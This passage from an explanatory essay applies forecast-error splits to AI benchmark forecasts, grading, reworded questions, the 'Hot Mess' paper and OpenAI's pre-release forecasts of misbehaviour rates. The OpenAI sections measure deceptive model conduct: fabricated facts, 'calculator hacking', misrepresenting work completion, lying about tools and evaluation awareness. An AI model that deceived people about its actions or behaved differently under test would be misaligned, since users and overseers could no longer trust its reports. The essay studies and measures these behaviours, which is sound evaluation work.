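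The AI Digest survey gives both the forecast and the outcome for four benchmarks in per cent. Its fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine-learning engineering and uses a different scale, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 |
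| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35.0 | 62 | 82.0 | −20.0 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 |
| Mean | | 29.1 | 62.5 | 69.1 | −6.6 |

The median forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. Their standard deviation was 17.1, close to the outcomes' 16.8, and r was 0.81. The MSE therefore splits as follows:

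152.4 = 42.9 (bias²) + 0.1 (unequal spread) + 109.4 (imperfect correlation)

Bias accounts for 28% of the squared error and imperfect correlation for nearly all the rest. The forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified to have by far the highest score, but Cybench finished slightly above it. Still, their median forecasts did far better than a persistence forecast, which repeats the scores from the time of the survey. The persistence forecast would have had a bias of −39.9 points, and the median forecasts have a skill of 0.91 relative to it.

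The Cybench error may have come partly from forecasters misjudging what companies would disclose, rather than what the technology could do. The outcome was the best score anyone reported, and according to Epoch AI, many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

With only four pairs, removing one can change the results substantially. The bias shrinks to −2.1 points without Cybench, and r falls to 0.46 without FrontierMath. The outcomes are also less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, which moved the bias from −5.0 to −6.6 points. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Cybench result covers only 39 of the 40 tasks. The model solved 32 of those 39, so counting the missing task as a failure would lower the outcome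 from 82% to 80%.

The forecasters did not all have the same information either. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the forecasts made before and after that announcement. The median forecast for the end of 2025 in the earlier group was already too low by the end of 2024. The 40% figure in the table combines both groups.

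Cotra had the opposite bias, overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark in the same survey. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament expected much lower scores than language models achieved on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Subtracting one group's past bias from another group's forecasts could therefore make them worse.

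### Automated and human grades

Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether written answers to benchmark questions are correct. If people grade a sample of the same answers, the model's grade can serve as the forecast and the human grade as the outcome. Human graders also make mistakes, so the split measures error relative to their judgment.

Reports usually give the agreement rate, the share of answers on which the two graders agree. With grades of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every disagreement has a squared error of 1, so the MSE is one minus the agreement rate. Suppose people pass 600 of 1,000 answers, and an automated grader disagrees with them on 50. If it passes 45 answers that people failed and fails 5 that people passed, its pass rate is 64%, four points too high. If there are 25 disagreements each way, its pass rate is 60%, the same as people's. Agreement is 95% and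 r is about 0.90 in both cases, but only the first grader inflates the benchmark score.

The split identifies the lenient grader, but the bias's share of the MSE can understate its leniency. A bias of 0.04 contributes its square, 0.0016, which is only 3% of the MSE of 0.05. With pass/fail grades, this share can never exceed the disagreement rate, even if every disagreement is in the same direction. Reporting the bias in percentage points is better. Evaluators who want to compare models can also treat each model's average grade as one case. Disagreements in opposite directions then largely cancel within each model, while a shared bias remains.

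In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two AI models check whether reworded questions kept their original meaning. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions, and agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. If the annotators saw only rewordings that had passed the checks, every automated grade in the sample was a pass, so r is undefined and the checks were too lenient by 2 to 8 percentage points. Errors of that size could affect the study's main results.

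### A benchmark score as a forecast of performance in use

People often read a benchmark score as a prediction of how well a model will do real work. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, discuss the view that a benchmark's main purpose should be to predict outcomes such as deployment failures and user satisfaction. Neither outcome is a percentage of correct answers, so pairing either with an accuracy score requires some conversion. Real work may also differ from the test. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks come with clear feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

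Rephrased questions partly substitute for the missing outcomes. Users rarely word a question exactly as a benchmark does, so we can treat accuracy on the published wording as the forecast and accuracy over several rewordings as the outcome. The difference estimates one source of bias but not others, such as users asking about different subjects.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five rewordings of each question. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording. That suggests a bias of about five points, although the averages may not cover exactly the same questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 28 models did better with the original wording, one did worse and five showed little difference.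 The rankings barely changed, with Kendall's tau (which is 1 when two rankings are identical) above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Faghih and colleagues report both accuracies for 13 models on four benchmarks, which is enough for the full split, with each model as one case. The figures below are calculated from their published accuracies. Their average over wordings includes the original wording.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
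|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Common misconceptions | Short factual questions |
| Bias (points) | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SD, original wording | 9.1 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| SD, average over wordings | 8.9 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 10.2 |
| r | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| **MSE** | **27.7** | **15.3** | **4.5** | **1.1** |
| From bias | 27.0 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
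| From unequal spread | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| From imperfect correlation | 0.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The original scores are safe for choosing between these models, because the correlations are almost perfect. But they overstate how often a model gets school mathematics right by about five points. On GSM8K, bias accounts for 97% of the squared error.

Every model scored between 3.3 and 6.4 points lower on GSM8K when the questions were reworded. One explanation is that models have seen these questions in training and do better with familiar wording. Another is that a few rewordings left out information needed to solve the problem, which would lower every model's score. Taking each model's most common answer across the wordings reduces the bias from 5.2 points to 1.3, but this would happen under either explanation. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check of the rewordings left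 their conclusions unchanged, which favours the first explanation.

Taylor diagrams do not seem to be commonly used for language-model scores, and they could be misleading because they omit bias. GSM8K has the largest error of the four benchmarks, almost all of it bias, but its normalised point would lie only 0.09 from the reference, closer than the points for MATH-500 (0.13) and TruthfulQA (0.12).

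Treating each model as a case also hides changes in its answers to individual questions. When GPT-3.5's most common answer across wordings was used for each GSM8K question, its accuracy was only 1.5 points higher than with the original wording. But that answer differed from the original one on 12.7% of the questions, with gains on some offsetting losses on others. Across all models and benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues found such mismatches on up to 23% of questions.

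The bias can be positive or negative. Jo and Wilson compared seven small open models on eight tasks, changing the instructions and sometimes the order of the answer options. The original wording gave accuracies up to 15 points too high or too low. On a rhyming task, the score was too low for a Llama model but too high for a Qwen and a Gemma model. Averaging over the three would cancel some of these errors and make the original wording look more accurate than it was for any of them. The errors were generally smaller for two newer OpenAI models, at up to about 8 points on a film-recommendation task.

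### Bias and variance over repeated runs

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split AI errors into squared bias and variance, but they use these terms differently. They ask a model the same question many times and measure how its answers vary. They want to find out whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently.

For most tests they collected at least 30 answers to each question. Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. They calculated error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance.

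Error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance), summed over questions

Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in 70% of runs. If a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the target is 1, the average result is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. For a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that fails in 10% of its runs scores 0.9.

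Over many questions, error-incoherence is no longer the same as accuracy. A model that always gets nine questions right and always gets the tenth wrong has 90% accuracy and an error-incoherence of zero. A model that gets every question right half the time has 50% accuracy and an error-incoherence of 0.5. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of the split, but squared error gave similar results.)

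The misordered forecaster from the five-task example shows how this differs from Murphy's split. Its errors cancel across tasks, so it has no bias in the forecasting sense. But if it gave the same five answers every time, Hägele and colleagues' method would count the whole MSE of 75 as squared bias, because it squares each task's average error before adding up the results. The variance would be zero, even though the forecasts differ from task to task.

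Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar average accuracy.

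The effect of model size was less consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance without changing the bias, as expected from theory. But an AI system that acts in the world often can't average this way, because it can't undo an action and try again.

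The paper drew strong objections, starting with its vocabulary. RobertM's main complaint in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* is that "incoherence" suggests confused behaviour, while the measure is only a ratio, so a model with tiny errors can have high error-incoherence and a broken model that always gives the same answer has none. One of the paper's authors conceded in reply that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, defended the ratio, arguing that if a capable model's remaining errors are mostly variance, any unintended goals it pursues will at least differ between runs.

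RobertM also argued that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings show the opposite. But one is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI systems by intelligence and coherence, and the other uses small models trained to imitate a mathematical optimiser, so neither is strong evidence about large language models. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and coherence as inconsistent, and call the link between coherence and task length their most robust finding.

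*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers could come from the questions, whichever model is answering. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one could support several. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule this out.

A large bias also doesn't show that a model is pursuing a wrong goal. A model that makes the same arithmetic mistake in every run has a large bias but no hidden aim. Sohl-Dickstein says that scheming against developers would show up as bias, but bias can be calculated only where the correct answer is known. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. They also believe that none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong behaviour, and warn that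 bias could dominate where training does reward it.

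## What does the split show about forecasts of AI misbehaviour?

OpenAI has published enough data to apply the full split to its forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists the forecast rate, the observed rate and the previous model's rate for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

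The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked every reply for every kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, the same grader checked the new model's replies to real users, and the share it flagged was the outcome.

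Ordinary safety tests can't forecast how often a model will misbehave in normal use, because evaluators choose the prompts to provoke failures. A model that fails on 20% of those prompts might fail one time in 10,000 in normal use. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into the two groups, the model classified almost all of the traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

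Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception. For example, in "fabricated facts" the model presents something as true when its written reasoning indicates that it isn't. In "calculator hacking" the model uses the web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something.

Each forecast and its outcome depend on the same grader, so the grader's mistakes can go unnoticed. A grader that missed half of all lies would halve both, and the forecast would look as accurate as before. The split therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts. The rates also cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data.

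Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gives 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two was 0.91. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. But 40 of the 60 pairs are retrospective, because the researchers simulated GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after their release. The team fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

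### The preregistered tests

The team preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, meaning that it publicly recorded its predictions and tests before seeing the results. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the model's release but a day before anyone inspected the outcomes. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March.

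The revision did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast of 36.5 was further from the observed rate of 63.4.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast more accurately than persistence, which uses the previous model's rates as the forecast. Another was that it would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To make those forecasts, the team fitted a line for each of nine disallowed-content categories, relating earlier models' results on the prompts to their rates in use, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate.

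Two errors were found after the team had seen the outcomes. One was in the code for the challenging-prompts forecasts, and fixing it made those forecasts more accurate. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and made persistence look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage.

| | First forecasts | Revised forecasts | After corrections |
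|---|---|---|---|
| **Against persistence** | | | |
| Categories where the simulation was better | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| p-value | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| **Against challenging prompts** | | | |
| Categories where the simulation was better | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| p-value | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The simulation never beat persistence convincingly, and after the corrections its average score was slightly worse. It beat the challenging prompts, although Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

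The challenging prompts were also easy to beat. Each line was fitted to only three earlier models, and the one for non-violent crime led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 when the observed rate was 11.4. The published score differences, summed over the nine categories, show that persistence would have beaten the challenging prompts by nearly as much as the simulation did (0.00052 against 0.00055).

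Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating persistence in 8 of 11 such categories. But persistence is bound to do badly in those categories, because its error is the size of the change in the rate.

Another hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. An automated search of real conversations found none, which supports the hypothesis if we assume the search detects any new kind that occurs at least ten times.

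### The split on a logarithmic scale

Here are the corrected GPT-5.4 figures, per 100,000 replies. The log error is the natural log of the forecast minus the natural log of the outcome, so it is −0.69 when the forecast is half the outcome and +0.69 when it is double.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disallowed content** | | | | |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | −0.55 |
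| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | −1.11 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | −0.52 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.40 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | −0.44 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | −0.18 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.26 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.00 |
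| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −0.44 |
| **Misalignment and evaluation awareness** | | | | |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | −0.93 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | −3.03 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.32 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | −0.81 |
| Misrepresents work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.08 |
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.38 |
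| Has evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.25 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −0.04 |

The split, skill scores and error shares from here on are new calculations based on rounded figures from Williams and colleagues, who did not apply Murphy's kind of split to these rates.

The mean log error, or bias, is −0.39. Since e^−0.39 is 0.68, the forecasts were typically about a third too low. The standard-deviation ratio is 1.09 and r is 0.88.

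0.753 = 0.152 (bias²) + 0.017 (unequal spread) + 0.583 (imperfect correlation)

Bias accounts for 20% of the squared error and imperfect correlation for 77%. The spread term is small, but the forecasts still varied too much, because with a correlation of 0.88 the best spread would have been 0.88 times that of the outcomes. This excess spread lowers the skill score by 0.05 when the reference forecast is the mean of the observed log rates.

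0.65 = 0.77 (r²) − 0.05 (conditional bias) − 0.07 (unconditional bias)

The skill of 0.65 is measured against a reference that is easy to beat. That reference gives every category the same rate, about 27 per 100,000, although the observed rates run from 2 to 322. Nobody at OpenAI would have expected extremism to be as common as fabricated facts. Persistence is a fairer reference, and the simulation's skill against it is −0.30.

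| | Simulation | Persistence | Simulation, without calculator hacking | Persistence, without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.39 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Standard-deviation ratio | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| r | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| **MSE** | **0.753** | **0.578** | **0.310** | **0.537** |
| From bias | 0.152 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| From unequal spread | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
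| From imperfect correlation | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.245 | 0.528 |

About three-quarters of the simulation's shortfall against persistence comes from its larger bias. This partly supports Williams and colleagues' explanation that the simulation has some fixed bias that matters most where rates barely changed. But the bias varies between categories. The disallowed-content forecasts were typically 32% too low. Excluding calculator hacking, the misalignment forecasts were only 7% too low, and five of the nine were too high. Raising all 20 forecasts by the same percentage would have made those five worse. Even with the best such increase, 48%, the simulation's MSE would have been 0.601, still slightly above persistence's.

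Calculator hacking alone accounts for 61% of the simulation's squared error. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the outcome was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Without that category, r rises to 0.95 and skill against persistence becomes +0.42.

The +0.42 is too generous to treat as the real result. Dropping a forecaster's worst miss after seeing it nearly always raises the score, and the comparison still includes persistence's own worst miss, on extremism. The dropped miss was also the kind a safety team most wants to avoid, because the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and it tripled. Together, the two skill scores show that the simulation was usually a little closer than persistence but had one failure large enough to outweigh that advantage.

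### Raw rates or logarithms?

The result also depends on the scale. On the raw rates, the forecast for calculator hacking misses by 33.5 per 100,000, while the forecast for fabricated facts misses by 195.1. Fabricated facts make up about 76% of the total squared error, and calculator hacking 2%.

The choice of scale depends on which errors matter most. Raw rates are useful for estimating how many more bad replies users will receive than expected. But they give a fabricated fact the same weight as an answer promoting extremism, and common categories dominate the score so much that it shows almost nothing about rare ones. On the logarithmic scale, a threefold underestimate counts the same whether the behaviour is rare or common. Williams and colleagues say they care more about such multiplicative errors than about absolute ones, because a large multiplicative error can change how much harm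 a developer expects from a category.

The weakness of the logarithmic scale is that chance can produce large multiplicative errors when events are rare. In the sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 represents two or three replies. One reply more or fewer would have changed the forecast by about 40%. A category with no flagged replies would have a rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count before calculating a forecast.

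Their tests therefore used a likelihood score, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. Suppose the grader flags K of N real replies, and the forecast rate is p.

Score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Each reply is either flagged or not, so this score matches how the data arise. It is also proper, like the Brier score. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), explains that a score of this kind allows for sampling noise when events are rare.

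We can see how by comparing the score with that of a perfect forecast. If q is the observed rate and both rates are small, the excess is approximately

q ln(q/p) + p − q ≈ (p − q)² / 2q

where the last step holds for small errors. This is the squared error divided by twice the rate. The variance of an observed rate due to chance is about q/N, so it is also proportional to the rate. Dividing by q therefore makes an error count for more when chance is less likely to explain it. For comparison, the squared log error is approximately (p − q)²/q² when errors are small, which gives even more weight to rare events. The likelihood score lies between the two scales.

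| | Squared error, raw rates | Likelihood score | Squared error, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the simulation's error** | | | |
| Fabricated facts | 76% | 45% | 6% |
| Calculator hacking | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| **Skill against persistence** | | | |
| All 20 categories | −0.92 | −0.37 | −0.30 |
| Without calculator hacking | −0.92 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Without fabricated facts | 0.47 | 0.21 | −0.23 |

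(For the likelihood score, skill compares the excess over a perfect forecast.)

With all 20 categories, the simulation scores worse than persistence on every scale. On each scale, removing a single category would reverse the result. That category is calculator hacking on the logarithmic scale and fabricated facts on the raw scale, so the category blamed for the loss could depend on which scale was reported.

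The grader may also miscount fabricated facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may lead the grader to flag replies wrongly in this category. If so, the grader's mistakes could account for part of the largest error on the raw scale.

The likelihood score doesn't split into bias, spread and correlation the way the MSE does. An evaluator who wants those parts has to choose between raw rates and logarithms. Logarithms are better for rates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, if the counts are published too, so that readers can see which log errors come from two or three cases.

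### Splitting the error by cause

Williams and colleagues instead split the forecast error by two possible causes. The first is the simulated environment. The unreleased model ran on a different system from the one that serves users, and its tools, such as web search, may have behaved differently. The second is that people may ask a new model different things from what they asked the old one.

To separate these causes, they ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered users' messages from its own real conversations. Any difference between this simulation and reality must come from the environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. The difference between this simulation and the earlier one comes from the conversations. On a log scale, the two differences add up exactly to the forecast error.

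ln(forecast/outcome) = ln(forecast/new simulation) + ln(new simulation/outcome)

The parts can have opposite signs, so they can cancel out. If the environment halved a rate and the shift in conversations doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. They suspect that the separate system for generating replies was the main cause, and say they have since fixed that problem.

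Realistic tools are harder to provide, especially for coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. The team therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To test the imitation, a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

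A shift in conversations is harder to fix, because nobody has the new model's conversations before its release. Using more recent conversations may help, because for a typical category the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. However, OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during those weeks.

Replacing recent conversations with ones from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a large shift, and it raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two further models, report an r of 0.65 for the WildChat forecasts and a best-fit line with a slope of 1.2, which they describe as close to proportional. The slope is hard to interpret because they don't say which variable they regressed on which. If they regressed outcomes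 on forecasts, the standard deviation of the forecasts was 0.65/1.2 = 0.54 times that of the outcomes, so the forecasts varied much too little. If they regressed forecasts on outcomes, it was 1.2/0.65 = 1.85 times that of the outcomes, so the forecasts varied far too much.

### What a developer can learn from each split

Engineers can use the split by cause to decide what to repair. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking, for example, would be a reason to work on the simulated system and its tools before collecting newer conversations. Murphy's split can't identify a cause, because a faulty environment could either add to the bias by lowering every rate or lower the correlation by distorting only the behaviours that involve tools.

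But the split by cause doesn't tell a developer how to use the next forecast if the faults remain. That depends on whether the forecasts share the same error, like those of the shifted forecaster in the five-task example. Most of the error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed between categories, so applying one correction to all of them would achieve little, and the developer needs to know which categories' forecasts to distrust. Outsiders can also calculate Murphy's split, because it requires only the published rates, whereas the split by cause requires the model and private conversations.

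The bias, spread and correlation can be calculated separately for the environment error and the conversation error. A bias that came entirely from the environment would be good news, because a developer can measure it before release by simulating the old model and comparing the simulated rates with that model's real rates.

OpenAI now does something similar. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it first simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and found that the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. That check covered disallowed content, not the deceptive behaviours where the largest GPT-5.4 error had occurred. OpenAI then forecast the change between the old and new models by comparing simulations of the two. If the simulation understates both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out, so the comparison removes shared bias without estimating it. It also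 removes errors specific to one category, as long as they affect both models equally.

It is still unclear whether the simulation's bias stays the same from one release to the next. The GPT-5.5 forecasts could have helped answer that, but OpenAI judged that comparing them fairly with the real rates wasn't feasible because it had changed the simulation so much since making them.

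## Does a high correlation over many tasks show that the forecasts work?

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.88 with the observed rates of misbehaviour on a logarithmic scale. The previous model's rates, which contain no information about GPT-5.4, had a correlation of 0.87 with those same observed rates. Both figures are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, and almost any sensible forecast would reflect that. When we pool forecasts and results from several tasks, a high correlation may show only that the forecaster knew which tasks usually have high numbers.

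### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Meteorologists have the same problem when they combine forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. The daily temperature varies at random around +α on one island and around −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Each forecast is a random draw from the same island's temperature distribution, so it is unrelated to that day's weather.

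The correlation r is zero on each island. If we pool equal numbers of days from the two islands, the mean forecast and the mean outcome are both zero. The average product of forecast and outcome is α × α on the warm island and (−α) × (−α) on the cold one, so the covariance is α². The forecasts and the outcomes each have a variance of 1 + α².

r = α²/(1 + α²)

With α = 1 the pooled r is 0.5, with α = 2 it is 0.8, and with α = 3 it is 0.9.

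The forecasts are equally inaccurate in all three cases, with an MSE of 2, the variance of the difference between two unrelated draws. Their apparent skill changes because the reference forecast, the pooled average of zero every day, has an MSE of 1 + α². When α = 2, this is 5, so the forecasts appear to have a skill of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Measured against the island's own average, which has an MSE of 1, their skill is −1.

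Hamill and Juras ran the experiment with a yes/no event, a temperature above zero. For each value of α, they simulated 40,000 days and turned each day's 100 random forecasts into a probability. Three common scores, including the Brier skill score, should have stayed at zero but rose steadily with α. Calculated from the normal distribution, the Brier skill score at α = 2 should be about 0.91. When the islands differ enough, every forecaster gets a nearly perfect score, so the score hardly separates good forecasters from mediocre ones.

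The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts for more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, using the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. Pooling every location gave 0.415, although most locations scored well below that. The average score was only about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and scored each group separately.

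Pooling also gives more weight to places where outcomes vary more. In another experiment, the forecasts were useless on one island and had an r of 0.9 on the other, and the event was a temperature above 2. When temperatures varied equally on both islands, the threat scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19. Tripling the standard deviation on the second island raised its own score from 0.42 to 0.53 but the pooled score from 0.19 to 0.50, because over 98% of the correctly forecast events now occurred there. A pooled r is affected in the same way, since tasks with widely varying scores contribute most to the covariance.

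Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and, if a single number is needed, averaging the scores weighted by group size. Scores for small groups are noisy, though, and one outlier can strongly affect an average of noisy skill scores. One can also redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature in the top half of the local range, but this may no longer answer the original question. Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero before trusting any other result. For numerical forecasts, meteorologists often use the anomaly correlation, which is calculated after subtracting the historical average.

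### Dividing a pooled correlation

Hamill and Juras call the problem Simpson's paradox in a 2006 conference abstract, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, use that name for an association in a whole population that may reverse within its subgroups. The islands are a milder case because the association disappears within each group rather than reversing.

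Suppose someone forecasts that two successive versions of a model will score 20 and then 30 on a hard task, and 80 and then 90 on an easy one. The actual scores are 30 and then 20 on the hard task, and 90 and then 80 on the easy one. The forecaster got the direction of change wrong on both tasks, yet the correlation across all four pairs of forecast and actual scores is 0.95.

The law of total covariance shows how this happens. It splits the covariance over all pairs into two parts.

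Pooled covariance = average covariance within tasks + covariance between task averages

For the islands, this is α² = 0 + α². Variance splits in the same way. Let Bf be the share of the forecasts' variance that lies between task averages, and Bo the same share for the outcomes. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r = r_between √(Bf × Bo) + r_within √[(1 − Bf)(1 − Bo)]

Here r_between is the correlation of the task averages. To get r_within, we subtract each task's average from its forecasts and its outcomes, then correlate what remains over all tasks. On the islands with α = 2, both shares are 0.8, r_between is 1 and r_within is 0, so the pooled r is 0.8.

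Pooling tasks can also hide a forecaster's skill within each task. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) uses constructed data for ten people measured five times each. The correlation between the two measures was 0.96 within people, but only 0.13 when calculated from each person's averages. A forecaster who tracks changes within each task well but misjudges each task's usual level could likewise have a low pooled correlation.

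### Pooling in AI evaluation

In machine translation, researchers judge automatic quality scores by how well the scores correlate with human grades. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained a deliberately inadequate scorer that was given only the source text, not the translation. It can learn that some texts are hard to translate, but it must give every translation of the same text the same score.

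This scorer ranked fourth, ahead of several established methods, in a Chinese-to-English comparison that pooled all translations. It fell to the bottom when Perrella and colleagues correlated scores separately for each source text and averaged the correlations. The same change raised a scorer based on GPT-4 from seventh to joint first.

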